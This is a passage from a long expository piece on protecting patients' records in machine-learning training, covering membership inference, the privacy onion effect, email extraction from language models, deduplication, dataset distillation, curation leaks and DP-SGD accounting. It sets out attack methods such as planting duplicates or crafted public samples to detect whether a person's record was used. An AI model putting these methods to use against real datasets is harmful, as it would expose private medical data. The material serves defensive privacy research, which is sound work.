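| 0.2% | 47% | 72% | 100% |

In two of the three collections, the kept images became easier to identify as the subset shrank. The third, CIFAR-10, shows no clear trend, and its 72% figure has a margin of 24 points either way. The subsets were also far smaller than any the hospital would consider, and the smallest set of faces had ten images.

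Removing a moderate amount of training data may do little to change what a model reveals. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) removed 5,000 random images from the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and the attack's success on the rest stayed almost the same.

In one recent experiment, however, a language model trained on less personal data revealed less of it. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) further trained GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on Wikipedia text into which they had inserted real email addresses. They then gave it 25,000 prompts and counted the addresses it produced. A model trained on half of the addresses produced 57 of them, and a model trained on all of them produced 283. The extra addresses also made the earlier ones up to about 7.5 times easier to extract.

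In that experiment, having fewer people in the data made those who remained safer on average. But the researchers gave every model three passes over its data, so they did not test a fixed training budget. They also left the surrounding text unchanged. Similar addresses share fragments such as first names, so training on one can help a model reproduce another. Whether a smaller dataset would put the hospital's patients at more or less risk depends on how the hospital trains the model and how much their records have in common.

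*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* reports that LiRA's success closely follows the ratio of a model's error on new records to its error on training records, so this ratio can serve as an easily computed warning sign. If it rises when the hospital switches to the subset, the risk has probably risen too. The gap between a model's accuracy on training records and its accuracy on new ones is a less reliable sign. In their original LiRA tests, Carlini and colleagues found that some models were 100 times as vulnerable as others with the same gap.

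### The privacy onion effect

Since a few unusual patients bear much of the risk, the hospital might remove only their records. *The Privacy Onion Effect* tests this idea on CIFAR-10. The researchers trained 200,000 models on random halves of the 50,000 images and ranked the images by how often LiRA classified their membership correctly. They then removed the 5,000 most exposed images, trained new models on the other 45,000 and repeated the attack.

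| Images under attack | True-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 1.5% |
| The 45,000 less exposed, before the removal | 0.1% |
| The same 45,000, after the removal | 0.6% |

The average risk fell by more than half, but the risk to the remaining images rose sixfold. Among 10,000 remaining members, the attack would now find 60 instead of 10. Carlini and colleagues call this the privacy onion effect, because removing one layer of exposed records uncovers another. Removing the images 100 at a time, and ranking the rest again after each step, gave almost the same result.

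They also tested other explanations. Measurement noise could not account for the effect, since two independent sets of 100,000 models agreed on 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed images. The smaller dataset could not account for it either, because removing random images had no such effect. The removal might also have freed capacity in the model to memorise other images, so the researchers replaced the removed images with 5,000 mislabelled ones from CIFAR-100, but the protection did not return.

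One explanation is that an unusual record's effect on the model is harder to detect while more extreme records like it are in the data. Suppose two young patients have a disease that normally affects the old. A model trained on either record will predict the other patient fairly well. If the hospital removes the first patient's record, the model can learn about the second patient's case only from her own record, so that record's effect becomes easier to detect.

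A few neighbours can provide much of an image's protection. The researchers picked ten images that had become much more exposed when all 5,000 images were removed, with the average attack advantage rising from 42% to 80%. For each of these, removing 25 carefully chosen images raised the advantage by 22 points. Even images that had been almost perfectly safe, with an advantage of 2%, reached 14% on average after a similar removal. An attacker who could get chosen records deleted could use this to expose a particular person.

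This complicates the right to withdraw. If the patients most at risk ask the hospital to delete their records, retraining the model without those records protects them but may expose patients whose records remain. A record that passed a privacy test last year may also fail this year because of other people's deletions, so the hospital would have to repeat the test whenever its training data changes.

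### Removing personal information from text

Before a hospital trains a language model on doctors' notes, an obvious precaution is to delete names, addresses and phone numbers. Borkar and colleagues studied what happens when deletion is incomplete. They extracted as many email addresses as they could from their model, deleted those addresses from the training text, trained again from the same starting point and repeated the attack with the same prompts. The retrained model no longer produced the deleted addresses, but it produced others that the first model had not. The prompts stopped extracting new addresses only after four rounds of deletion.

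Deleting a random 10% of the addresses also exposed new ones. To rule out chance, the researchers trained five more models on the unchanged data, and the models trained after a deletion revealed more distinct addresses than those five. The newly exposed addresses had been close to memorised from the start, since they were already unusually easy for the original model to predict. This is consistent with the finding that more addresses raise the average risk, because deleting some people's addresses can make the rest safer on average and still expose particular people among them.

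Four rounds were enough only for those prompts and for a model that always output the most likely next word. When the model sampled at random from several likely words, as commercial chatbots usually do, the researchers extracted up to 800 times as many addresses. A hospital that stops deleting when its own test finds nothing may have stopped too early.

Training on new text can also expose old text. Borkar and colleagues saved their model at regular intervals and found that they could not extract up to a third of the memorised addresses soon after the model was trained on them, but could extract them later. The cause was usually overlapping text in the later training data, such as another address with the same name. When the researchers removed that text, they could not extract 167 of 177 such addresses. A hospital that updates its model with new notes therefore has to test it for leaks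 from the old notes too.

It is unclear how much of this applies to medical notes. Email addresses inserted into Wikipedia articles are an artificial case. Borkar and colleagues also mention earlier work in which simple techniques largely failed to extract sensitive data from a model trained on clinical notes.

### Removing duplicates

Removing repeated passages has worked better than removing people's data. Kandpal and colleagues found that language models reproduce a passage that occurs ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that occurs once. They also compared two models with 1.5 billion parameters, one trained on a large collection of web text and the other on the same collection without its repeated passages. In a million samples from each model, they found 1.43 million distinct training passages for the first and 68,000 for the second, a 21-fold reduction.

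This protection reduces the model's quality little, if at all. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) reports that removing duplicates generally does not harm a model's ability to predict text, and sometimes improves it. A second copy of a passage adds hardly any information. In a hospital's data, the obvious duplicates to remove are records entered twice and paragraphs that doctors copy from one note to the next.

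Kandpal and colleagues also found that when a model trained without duplicates does reproduce a training passage, an attacker can still recognise it as training data. They tried three methods for telling memorised passages from new text, and two became much weaker after deduplication. The third method compares the model's predictions with those of a second model, much as LiRA does, and its AUC fell only from 0.88 to 0.87.

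In the later onion experiments, Carlini and colleagues removed 5,275 duplicates from CIFAR-10, and some of the remaining images became much easier to attack. For the five images most affected, removing one or two duplicates raised the attack's advantage by an average of 42 percentage points. While a copy is in the training data, the model behaves much the same with or without the original, so the attacker can't tell whether the original was there.

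Duplicates hide a person only when the copies come from different people, for example when two patients have identical records. This is no reason to keep duplicates, because two copies of the same patient's record make it easier for an attacker to detect whether the hospital used her data at all.

The email experiments show that exact deduplication is not enough to prevent extraction. Borkar and colleagues inserted every address exactly once and could still extract some, with help from similar addresses. Kandpal and colleagues left such near-duplicates for future work because they are much harder to detect. A patient with five admissions may have five records that share most of their values, but if no two are identical, exact deduplication would keep them all.

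### Replacing records with synthetic ones

Dataset distillation, also called dataset condensation, computes a few artificial examples that can stand in for the whole dataset in training, rather than choosing a subset of the real ones. The hospital might turn its 10,000 records into 100 artificial ones and train only on those. Dong and colleagues argued that this protects privacy without further measures, and their paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

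Their proof concerns a method called distribution matching. It starts from some initial examples and adjusts them until their average features, as computed by randomly initialised neural networks, match those of the real data. The proof simplifies the networks to linear functions. Each finished example is then

s_i* = s_i − (average of the starting examples) + (average of the real records),

where s_i is the example it started from. Unless a patient's record served as a starting example, it affects the result only through the average of the n real records. Removing it shifts every synthetic example by an amount proportional to 1/n.

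The next step concerns the model trained on the m synthetic examples. Dong and colleagues assume that training produces a model with parameters θ with a probability proportional to

exp(−Σ l(θ, s_i*)),

where l is the model's error on one example. If one patient's removal shifts each example by about 1/n, the sum of the m errors changes by about m/n, and so does the logarithm of the probability of any given model. Dong and colleagues conclude that ε is of the order of m/n. For 100 synthetic patients made from 10,000 real ones, that would be 0.01 times a constant that the proof leaves open.

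### Where the proof fails

Carlini, Feldman and Nasr (2022) replied in *No Free Lunch in "Privacy for Free"* that the assumption about training already implies the conclusion. Choosing a model at random with those probabilities is the exponential mechanism, a standard way to achieve differential privacy. Its ε is twice the range of the error function, whatever the data. A hospital that trained this way on the raw records would still have a guarantee, so the privacy would not come from distillation.

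Ordinary training does not produce models in this way. Dong and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that repeated training runs give different parameters. This shows that training is somewhat random, but the proof requires the parameters to follow one particular distribution, and nothing in ordinary training ensures that they do.

The linear formula is also of little help in understanding useful distillation. If the starting examples are a random selection of real records, their average is close to the average of all the records, so the two terms nearly cancel and the "synthetic" patients are almost exact copies of real ones. If the starting examples are random noise, the result is the same noise shifted so that its average matches the data's, which is no better for training a model.

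The proof does not cover people whose records served as starting examples, and Dong and colleagues' tests show that these people are exposed. With 1% of the images as starting examples, a simple attack on distribution matching had an advantage of 47% to 84% across the three collections. These people are in much the same position as the patients whose records are kept in an ordinary subset.

### The experimental reply

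Dong and colleagues also reported that distillation from random noise resisted attack far better than training on a random subset. On CIFAR-10, the attack's advantage was 1.06% against distillation and 92.8% against a 1% subset. Carlini and colleagues found that the first figure was measured over all members of the original dataset, but the second only over the kept images and an equal number of left-out ones. Over the whole original dataset, the advantage against the subset was 1.6%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the result for distillation.

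The 92.8% is still the better guide to the risk for people whose records are kept in a subset. Distillation from noise has no such group, because every record contributes equally to the averages. It may therefore spread the risk more evenly, though an average can still expose someone with few similar records.

Carlini and colleagues demonstrated this with an extreme case. They made two versions of CIFAR-10, one with a single image in a particular category and the other with two. After running distribution matching from random noise many times on each version, they could tell with 100% accuracy which version a trained model came from. Under differential privacy with a small ε, the two versions would have been hard to tell apart. The hospital's equivalent is a disease with only one or two patients, whose data alone determines the synthetic examples for that disease.

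Privacy by distillation wasn't free in accuracy either, as the results on CIFAR-10 show.

| Method | Accuracy | ε | Attack advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution matching, 1% of the original size | 59% | none | 1.06% |
| DP-SGD on the same network | 61% | 8 | 2.8% |
| DP-SGD, best earlier result | 66% | 2 | below 0.8% |

The best ordinary models exceed 96% accuracy. Carlini and colleagues consider the difference between the first two attack results to be within the margin of error. DP-SGD thus gave better accuracy and a proven bound, although an ε of 8 is a weak bound. A later section compares other defences at equal accuracy.

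### Distillation with noise

Distillation can provide a privacy guarantee if the hospital adds noise to what it computes from the records. *Improving Noise Efficiency in Privacy-preserving Dataset Distillation* (Zheng, Dasu and colleagues, ICCV 2025) states that distillation alone offers none. Its method draws a random batch of real images, computes the features of each with a randomly initialised network, and scales down any feature vector above a fixed length to limit each image's influence. It then averages the vectors and adds noise. After 10,000 rounds, it stores the noisy averages and no longer needs the real images.

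Next, it adjusts the synthetic images over 200,000 steps to match the stored averages. The post-processing property ensures that these steps don't weaken the guarantee. Earlier methods computed a new noisy average from the real data at every step, so they had to either take too few steps or add too much noise. Zheng and colleagues further reduce the damage from the noise by keeping only the 500 most informative of 2,048 feature dimensions. They choose these dimensions using images from Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, so the choice doesn't weaken the guarantee either.

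The table shows the accuracy of models trained on the synthetic CIFAR-10 images, with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ for the private methods.

| Synthetic images per category | Without noise | Zheng and colleagues | Best earlier private method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.1% | 50.6% | 39.4% |
| 50 | 60.6% | 52.3% | 42.3% |

With ten images per category, the privacy guarantee lowers accuracy by only 1.5 points. Distillation itself causes most of the loss, since even without noise, accuracy is more than 40 points below that of the best ordinary models. A hospital that only wants a disease model would probably do better to train it privately on all its records. Distillation makes more sense if the hospital wants to give researchers a small dataset they can reuse without any further loss of privacy.

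Medical data would be harder to distil than photographs of cars and animals, because public image generators are trained on little of it. Zheng and colleagues suggest training a private generator on the sensitive data instead, which uses part of the total ε. They did this for images of handwritten digits and clothing, using a fifth of ε for the generator, but they warn that the method may perform worse on specialised datasets with few records.

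## What the choice of records reveals about people left out

When the hospital tosses a coin for each patient, one patient's record has no effect on whether another's stays. Most coreset rules instead compare records with one another, so a record that the hospital discards can still influence which others it keeps. The published subset, or a model trained on it, may then contain information about people whose records were left out.

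A rule applied to each record separately can also reveal information about people whose records are left out. Suppose the hospital publishes the records of all patients with a high result on a certain blood test. If a woman's colleague knows she is a patient there and finds no record that fits her, the colleague learns that her result was not high.

### An example with nearest neighbours

A disease model can learn a lot from patients near the border between ill and healthy. A hospital might therefore keep a record only if the patient closest in age has a different diagnosis. Suppose Ann is 60 and has the disease, and Bob is 64 and doesn't. An attacker knows both records and wants to find out about Cal, who is 61.

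| Cal | Records the rule keeps |
|---|---|
| Not in the data | Ann and Bob |
| In the data, with the disease | Bob |
| In the data, without the disease | Ann and Cal |

If Cal has the disease, he replaces Bob as Ann's nearest neighbour. Ann and Cal have the same diagnosis, so the rule drops them both. An attacker who sees only Bob's record in the published subset knows that Cal is a patient and has the disease, although the hospital never published Cal's record. The published subset contains only Bob's record with probability 1 if Cal's record is in the data and probability 0 if it isn't, so the rule gives Cal no differential privacy guarantee for any δ below 1.

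Few attackers know every other record. Among 10,000 patients, many would also be about Cal's age, and his presence would usually change little. The people most at risk are again those with few similar patients.

### An older case: coarsened tables

Researchers first described this problem in coarsened tables. Xiao, Tao and Koudas (2010), in *Transparent Anonymization*, explain an attack that another team published in 2007. A hospital replaces ages and postcodes with ranges just wide enough that no disease accounts for more than half of the patients in any group. Cate and Don are both 32, live in the same postcode and have gastritis. A group of these two would break the rule, so the hospital groups them with four older patients. The published group of six has two cases of gastritis and one case each of four other diseases.

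An attacker who knows the rule, and knows from a voter list who the six patients are, can work out why the algorithm didn't separate Cate and Don from the others. The four older patients would break the rule only if three of them had the same disease, and no disease occurs three times among the six. Cate and Don must therefore break the rule as a separate group, which means they share a disease. Only gastritis occurs twice, so both have gastritis.

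Using wider ranges than necessary would stop this attack, but Xiao and colleagues show that other features of an algorithm can leak information in a similar way. They conclude that a method has to protect people even from an attacker who knows exactly how the method works. Differential privacy meets this requirement.

### Scores and duplicates

Selection rules often give each record a score, and these scores can also leak information. *Threshold KNN-Shapley* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) studies scores given to people to show how much their data is worth. Its example is a marketplace created by the Mayo Clinic, where companies pay for patients' medical records. A record is usually worth less if the data contains many like it, so a patient's score reveals something about the patients who resemble her. In tests on nine datasets, an attack that used some records' scores to detect whether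 another record was in the data reached an AUC of up to 0.77, though most results were below 0.65. Several patients could also pool their scores to learn more. Wang and colleagues propose a score based on the number of neighbours within a fixed distance, because it is easier to make differentially private.

Removing duplicates usually improves privacy, but it also makes whether one record is kept depend on another. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that exploits this by adding a wrongly labelled copy of a target image to the training data. A filter that deletes all duplicates removes both images if the target is already there. Otherwise, the copy stays and the model learns the wrong label. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified 99.6% of the target images that were in the training data, compared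 with 6.2% for the LiRA attack. When the filter kept one copy at random, it identified 45.6%.

Such a filter can undermine a formal guarantee. In another test, the researchers added 256 near-duplicates of one image, which the filter would mostly remove if that image was in the data and keep if it wasn't. They then trained models on the filtered data with DP-SGD. Its ε describes the effect of one record in the filtered data, but here changing one record before filtering changed about 256 records afterward. Using the attack, the researchers found that the real ε values were at least 7.5, 17 and 22 when the stated values were 1, 1.5 and 3.

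The same problem can arise in federated learning if the server defends against fake participants by giving less weight to updates that look too similar. In a test with five participants, an attacker who joined with data similar to the target's could tell with 85% accuracy whether the target was taking part.

Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend removing duplicates, because repeated records leak much more. Their attacks also work only if someone can insert data, which is harder to do with a hospital's files than with a collection of web pages. *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing* (2024) shows how to bound the extra privacy loss from steps such as deduplication, so a hospital could include that loss in the ε it reports.

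### Private records that only guide the choice

A hospital with too few scans to train a good model might instead use them to pick the public images most useful for its patients' cases, then train on those images alone. The model would never process a patient's scan, so it might seem safe to release.

Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues tested this assumption in *Curation Leaks* (2026). They used private sets of photographs, satellite images and tissue images to choose a subset of 12.8 million captioned public images. They then attacked three possible releases: the scores of the public images, the chosen subset, and a model trained on that subset. The attacker knows the public images, the selection rule and a particular person's image, and tries to find out whether that person's image was in the private set.

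One of the two selection rules scores a public image x by its similarity to the closest private image:

s(x) = max over t of sim(x, t).

Here t stands for a private image, and sim measures how alike two images are after a neural network has turned each into a list of numbers. The other rule, based on a method called TRAK, takes an average over all n private images:

s(x) = (1/n) × Σ g(x, t),

where g estimates how much training on x would help the model with t.

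A maximum leaks information about individuals more easily than an average because it comes from a single private image. Suppose a public image has a similarity of 0.9 to Ann's scan, 0.8 to Bob's and 0.7 to Cal's, and the hospital publishes a maximum of 0.8. If these are the only candidates, Bob's scan must be in the private set because only his gives 0.8. Ann's can't be, because it would have raised the score to 0.9. Cal's could be in or out. In an average over 1,000 scans, each scan contributes only a thousandth of the score, so a single score doesn't identify anyone.

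Averaging protects less when the attacker sees many exact scores. Each exact score gives the attacker an equation about who is in the private set, as the published totals did in the census attack. Wahdany and colleagues report that attacks on TRAK's scores did little better than guessing in their main tests. But with a private set of 1,000 photographs, an attack on those scores found every member at a false-positive rate of 1%. The same test found 98.4% of members under the maximum rule.

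Detection depends heavily on how many numbers the average contains. Replacing the maximum with the similarity to an average private image cut detection from 98.4% to 1.6% without any added noise. That average has only 768 numbers, too few to solve for 1,000 unknown members, whereas TRAK's has 32,768.

### Members with no influence

Under the maximum rule, a private image affects the scores only if it is the closest one to some public image. In a medical set of tissue images, 98.28% of the private images were not the closest to any of the 12.8 million public ones, compared with 34.16% in a set of everyday photographs. Adding or removing an image that is not the closest to any public one changes no score, so its owner faces little risk from this kind of leak.

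Private images that influence the selection can be very exposed, even if the attacker sees only which public images the hospital chose. The attacker guesses who is in the private set, runs the selection rule on that guess, compares the result with the hospital's actual selection and corrects the guess. After about ten rounds, this attack recovered the private images that had any influence.

Removing the most exposed people doesn't solve the problem, because others then become more exposed. This is called the privacy onion effect, and it appears here too. The most vulnerable 5% of images in a private set were the closest private images to 31.1% of the public ones. When they were removed, other private images became the closest, and the risk rose for more than 80% of those that remained.

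### Detecting members through the final model

An attacker who can only query the final model has to prepare the attack before the hospital makes its selection. He plants a few samples among the public images, which is feasible if they come from the open web. He designs each sample so that the selection rule should pick it only if a particular person's image is in the private set, and so that it should leave a recognisable trace in any model trained on it. Under the maximum rule, this attack did best on a private set of 100 satellite images, where it found 21.4% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%.

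A real attacker would probably succeed less often than in these tests. Training a large model for every test was impractical, so the researchers inferred success from whether the rule had selected the planted samples. They checked separately that five planted samples leave a detectable trace, even in a model trained on a million images. An attacker would have to find that trace in the model's answers, and would sometimes miss it.

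A false-positive rate of 1% is also too high for searching a large population. If 100 of 10,000 people were members, most accusations would be wrong. The attack is more dangerous when the attacker already has a short list of suspects.

With small private sets, TRAK's averaging leaked even more through the final model than the maximum did, but the attack on TRAK weakened quickly as the set grew. Averaging would therefore give little protection to a hospital that uses public images because it has only a few patients with a rare disease.

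### Making the selection differentially private

Wahdany and colleagues repaired both rules by adding noise. For the maximum, they added it to every similarity before taking the largest. For TRAK, they limited how much each private image could contribute and added noise to the average. The table shows the share of members that an attack on the scores found at a false-positive rate of 1%. Guessing would find 1%.

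| ε (δ = 10⁻⁵) | Maximum | TRAK average |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 98.4% | 100% |
| 100 | 5.4% | 33.2% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 1.7% |

The low rates at ε = 10 are measurements, and the guarantee is much weaker. It caps the true-positive rate at about e^10, or 22,000, times the false-positive rate. At a false-positive rate of 1%, that cap is above 100%, so it sets no limit. The researchers also built the attack from selection runs without noise. An attack adapted to the defence might do better, as Aerni and colleagues found with other defences.

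The repair of the maximum rule has a further problem. The published formula sets the noise for the score of one public image, but the hospital would compute 12.8 million scores from the same private set. Since ε values add up over repeated releases, the guarantee for all the scores together is far weaker than ε = 10. The TRAK version avoids this by adding noise once, to the average. Computing scores from the noisy average is post-processing, so it does not weaken the guarantee further.

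Wahdany and colleagues did not measure how much the noise reduces accuracy. Chen, Afonja and colleagues (2026) measured this for a coarser kind of choice in *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning*. Their method uses private chest X-rays to set the weight that each diagnostic task in a public X-ray collection gets in training, rather than to score single images. The result is a short list of weights, which needs much less noise than millions of scores.

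The method uses 10% of the private training records to choose the weights and the rest to fine-tune the model, both with DP-SGD. No record is used in both steps, so the total ε is the larger of the two values rather than their sum. Even a few weights can leak information about the records, but noise protects well against this. In an audit of the weights alone, an attack showed an ε of up to 5.6 without noise and up to 0.131 with noise set for ε = 1.

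Privacy reduced accuracy only slightly. The models distinguished patients with a disease from those without it with an AUC of 0.711 for one public collection and 0.717 for another. When the researchers chose the weights without privacy and used all the private records for both steps, the AUCs were 0.712 and 0.723. Privately chosen weights also scored about 0.03 higher than equal weights for all tasks. The public X-rays also came from patients, but the privacy guarantee doesn't cover those patients.

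### Can a model reveal who was considered and rejected?

*Curation Leaks* concerns private records that the model was never meant to train on. In ordinary subset training, the hospital trains on some records from a pool of candidates and discards the rest. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *CoLA* that an attacker can infer who was in the pool, including people whose records the hospital left out. This could matter a great deal if the pool came from HIV screening or recruitment for a clinical trial. If the attacker knows that the hospital considered and rejected someone's record, he may also be able to narrow down that person's test results.

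The Choice Leakage Attack (CoLA) relies on selection rules tending to favour the same records repeatedly. The attacker takes overlapping batches of 20,000 images, runs the hospital's selection rule on each batch and counts how often it picks each image. A high count marks the image as a likely member. For this method, the attacker needs to know the rule and roughly what share of the records it keeps. An attacker without that knowledge instead groups similar images and gives high scores to those that are consistently near the centre of a group.

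Li and colleagues tested the first version with nine selection rules on CIFAR-10, including GLISTER and herding. The table gives the average AUC for telling whether an image was in the candidate pool and for telling whether the model was trained on it.

| Share of pool kept | In the pool: CoLA | In the pool: LiRA | Trained on: CoLA | Trained on: LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
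| 40% | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| 60% | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| 80% | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.60 |

Li and colleagues conclude that training on a subset amplifies privacy leakage, but CoLA's scores can't show that the trained model leaks. The published formulas for the scores don't use the model's answers. The scores come from the candidate data and the selection rule, or from grouping the data with a separate model. The paper describes a "clear decoupling from the target model". An attacker would get the same scores if the hospital had never trained a model.

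It is also unclear how CoLA could identify the candidates. The paper gives two definitions of the dataset from which the attacker takes his batches. One includes only the candidates, both kept and left out, so the attacker already has the list he is supposed to infer. The other also includes outsiders, who were never in the pool.

The rule can't distinguish outsiders from candidates unless the two groups differ in some way. If the hospital draws its pool at random from a larger set of patients, and the attacker runs the rule on batches from that larger set, nothing in his calculation depends on who was in the pool. The AUC should then be about 0.5. An AUC of 0.97 suggests that information about the real pool entered the batches, or that candidates and outsiders were different kinds of images.

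The tests on language models have a related weakness. CoLA reached an AUC above 0.8 for pool membership with one small model, again without using the model's answers. But a simple comparison of the words in the texts, which also doesn't query the model, beat all the other attacks. The member and non-member texts must therefore have differed in content, which may explain part of CoLA's success.

The results for training membership are easier to accept. Someone who has the candidate records and knows the selection rule can run it and predict which records the hospital kept. Publishing the details of a selection can therefore reveal who is in the training data, but only to an attacker who already has those people's records.

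Kept records can also leak through the model. In *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?*, Zhao and Zhang (2025) selected subsets of 20,000 images either at random or with a scoring rule that favours images the model learns and then forgets. Neither method protected the selected images. The scoring rule kept 74% of the mislabelled images, compared with about 40% for random selection, and leaked significantly more than random selection did. Some images that would have been very safe in the full dataset became much more exposed once a rule had selected them.

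The LiRA columns in *CoLA* are the better evidence about people left out, because LiRA queries the trained model. Its AUC for pool membership was only 0.51 to 0.62, and the pool includes the kept records. With 80% of the pool kept, an AUC of 0.65 for the kept records and 0.5 for the others would give the same 0.62 overall. LiRA may have been weaker than usual, since *CoLA* used only eight comparison models, but these results don't show that an ordinary trained model reveals whose records the hospital considered and discarded. The stronger evidence that a model can reveal records it never trained on comes from the attacks on deduplication and curation, which rely on planted data.

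## How differential privacy and federated learning protect training data

Differential privacy and federated learning don't require the hospital to discard anything, so it can train on the records of all 10,000 patients.

### One step of DP-SGD

Most modern models learn in many small steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of records and computes a gradient, a list with one number per parameter. Each number shows how the model's error would change if that parameter increased slightly. The program then adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. An unusual patient record can produce a much larger gradient than the other records in the batch and largely determine the step.

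DP-SGD, which Google researchers introduced in 2016, limits this influence. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, describe a general version, which repeats these steps:

1. Draw a random batch of records.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each record in the batch.
3. Clip the gradients: shorten any that exceed a fixed length to that length, without changing their direction.
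4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise from a bell curve to every number in the total, and divide by the planned batch size.
5. Update the parameters with the result.

Take a model with only two parameters, a clipping limit of 1 and a batch of three patients.

| Patient | Gradient | Length | Clipped gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, 0.4) |
| Bob | (−0.6, 0) | 0.6 | (−0.6, 0) |
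| Cal | (6, 8) | 10 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Total | (5.7, 8.4) | | (0.3, 1.2) |

The program adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each number in the clipped total. If it draws 0.9 and −0.6, the total becomes (1.2, 0.6), and dividing by 3 gives (0.4, 0.2). With a step size of 0.1, the two parameters fall by 0.04 and 0.02.

Without Cal, the clipped total would have been (−0.3, 0.4), and noise of 1.5 and 0.2 would have given the same result, (1.2, 0.6). By the formula for the bell curve, that result is about 1.75 times as likely with Cal's record as without it. Even someone who knows Ann's and Bob's records exactly therefore gets only weak evidence that Cal is in the data. Without clipping, Cal's record would have shifted the total by 10, and noise of this size could not have hidden it.

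The noise also badly distorts the update in such a small batch, where the clipped average would otherwise be (0.1, 0.4). But the noise added to the total doesn't have to grow with the batch, so in a batch of 1,000 patients the same noise would typically change the average by only about 0.001. This is why private training uses very large batches.

### Adding up the steps

Training takes thousands of steps, and each one reveals a little more about the data. DP-SGD's guarantee holds even against an attacker who sees every noisy update, although most attackers see only the finished model.

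Adding up the ε values of all the steps would greatly overstate the total privacy loss. Gaussian differential privacy, a variant suited to bell-curve noise, uses a single number μ instead. Suppose a number is drawn from one of two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, whose centres are 1 apart. If a procedure has μ = 1, telling whether a patient's record was used is at least as hard as telling which curve the number came from. A smaller μ corresponds to curves that are closer together, and so to stronger privacy.

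One step that uses every record has μ = 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise divided by the clipping limit. *Optimal Membership Inference Bounds for Adaptive Composition of Sampled Gaussian Mechanisms* (Mahloujifar, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2022) proves that T such steps are no riskier than a single step in which each record has √T times as much influence. The total is therefore μ = √T/σ, so 100 steps need only ten times the noise of one step for the same privacy.

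Random batches lower μ further through privacy amplification by subsampling. If each batch contains a share q of the records and the noise is large, a rough formula is

μ ≈ q × √T/σ.

*Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) examines an image classifier trained with q = 0.33, T = 2,000 and σ = 9.4. The rough formula gives μ = 1.57, which agrees with the value in Kulynych's *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ! Reporting privacy guarantees in machine learning*. Such approximations can make a model look more private than it is, so Gomez and colleagues use programs called accountants, which calculate the guarantee almost exactly. A hospital would normally choose ε, δ, the batch size and the number of steps in advance, then use an accountant to calculate how much noise to add.

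The formula also shows why discarding records makes private training harder. If the hospital trains on 2,000 patients instead of 10,000, with the same batch size and number of steps, q is five times as large. The hospital then needs about five times as much noise to give those 2,000 patients the same protection.

### From ε to a limit on attacks

With δ included, the two limits that differential privacy sets on the true-positive rate of a membership inference attack are:

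true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

true-positive rate ≤ 1 − e^−ε × (1 − false-positive rate − δ).

Whichever limit is lower applies. The table gives the highest possible true-positive rate at three false-positive rates. The first three rows assume δ is small enough to ignore. The last row uses the image classifier's full guarantee, ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Guarantee | At 0.1% false positives | At 1% | At 10% |
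|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | 0.27% | 2.7% | 27% |
| ε = 3 | 2.0% | 20% | 95.5% |
| ε = 8 | above 99.9% | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |
| μ = 1.57 | 6.4% | 22% | 61% |

Taken alone, ε = 8 gives a patient almost no assurance, since it allows an attack that finds nearly everyone. But the same training run also satisfies many other pairs of ε and δ, which together rule out such an attack. Mahloujifar and colleagues found a similar gap for a DP-SGD run at ε = 4. The usual conversion from ε limits an attack's advantage to about 97%, while their direct analysis limits it to 36%.

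Comparing models by ε alone can therefore mislead. Kulynych points out that a procedure with Gaussian noise and ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵ is less private than one with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹. If a hospital publishes either μ or the noise level, batch size and number of steps, patients' representatives have enough information to check its privacy claim.

The 2020 US census is the best-known deployed system with a large ε. The Census Bureau reported ε = 19.61 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ for the data used to redraw voting districts. In *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026) started from the Bureau's original guarantee, which uses another variant of differential privacy, and calculated the ε that would set the same limit on attacks with δ = 0. This equivalent ε is 4.25 at a false-positive rate of 1% and 2.94 at 5%.

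The census guarantee is thus much stronger than you would expect from an ε of 19.61, but it is still weak. With an ε of 4.25, an attack with a false-positive rate of 1% can find up to 70% of its targets.

### Why models with a large ε resist known attacks

Real attacks are usually far less successful than these limits allow. For example, when Abowd and colleagues tested the new census system on the 2010 data, inferences about the most exposed people were barely better than guessing.

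Differential privacy assumes an attacker who may know every record except the target's. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) analyses a more realistic attacker, who has a general idea of what the data looks like but isn't certain of any record in it. The attacker's uncertainty hides the target much as added noise does.

Suppose the hospital publishes its number of disease cases at ε = 5, which typically changes the figure by only about 0.2. An attacker who knows that exactly 500 of the other patients have the disease can easily tell whether Ann is the 501st. If he knows only that about 5% of patients have it, he expects 500 cases, give or take 22, so he can learn almost nothing about Ann from the published figure.

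The guarantee also has to hold for the worst possible dataset. According to Gomez and colleagues, attacks come close to the limits computed by privacy accountants when the attacker can choose the entire training set, often a very artificial one. Attacks on models trained on ordinary patient records seldom expose anyone so clearly.

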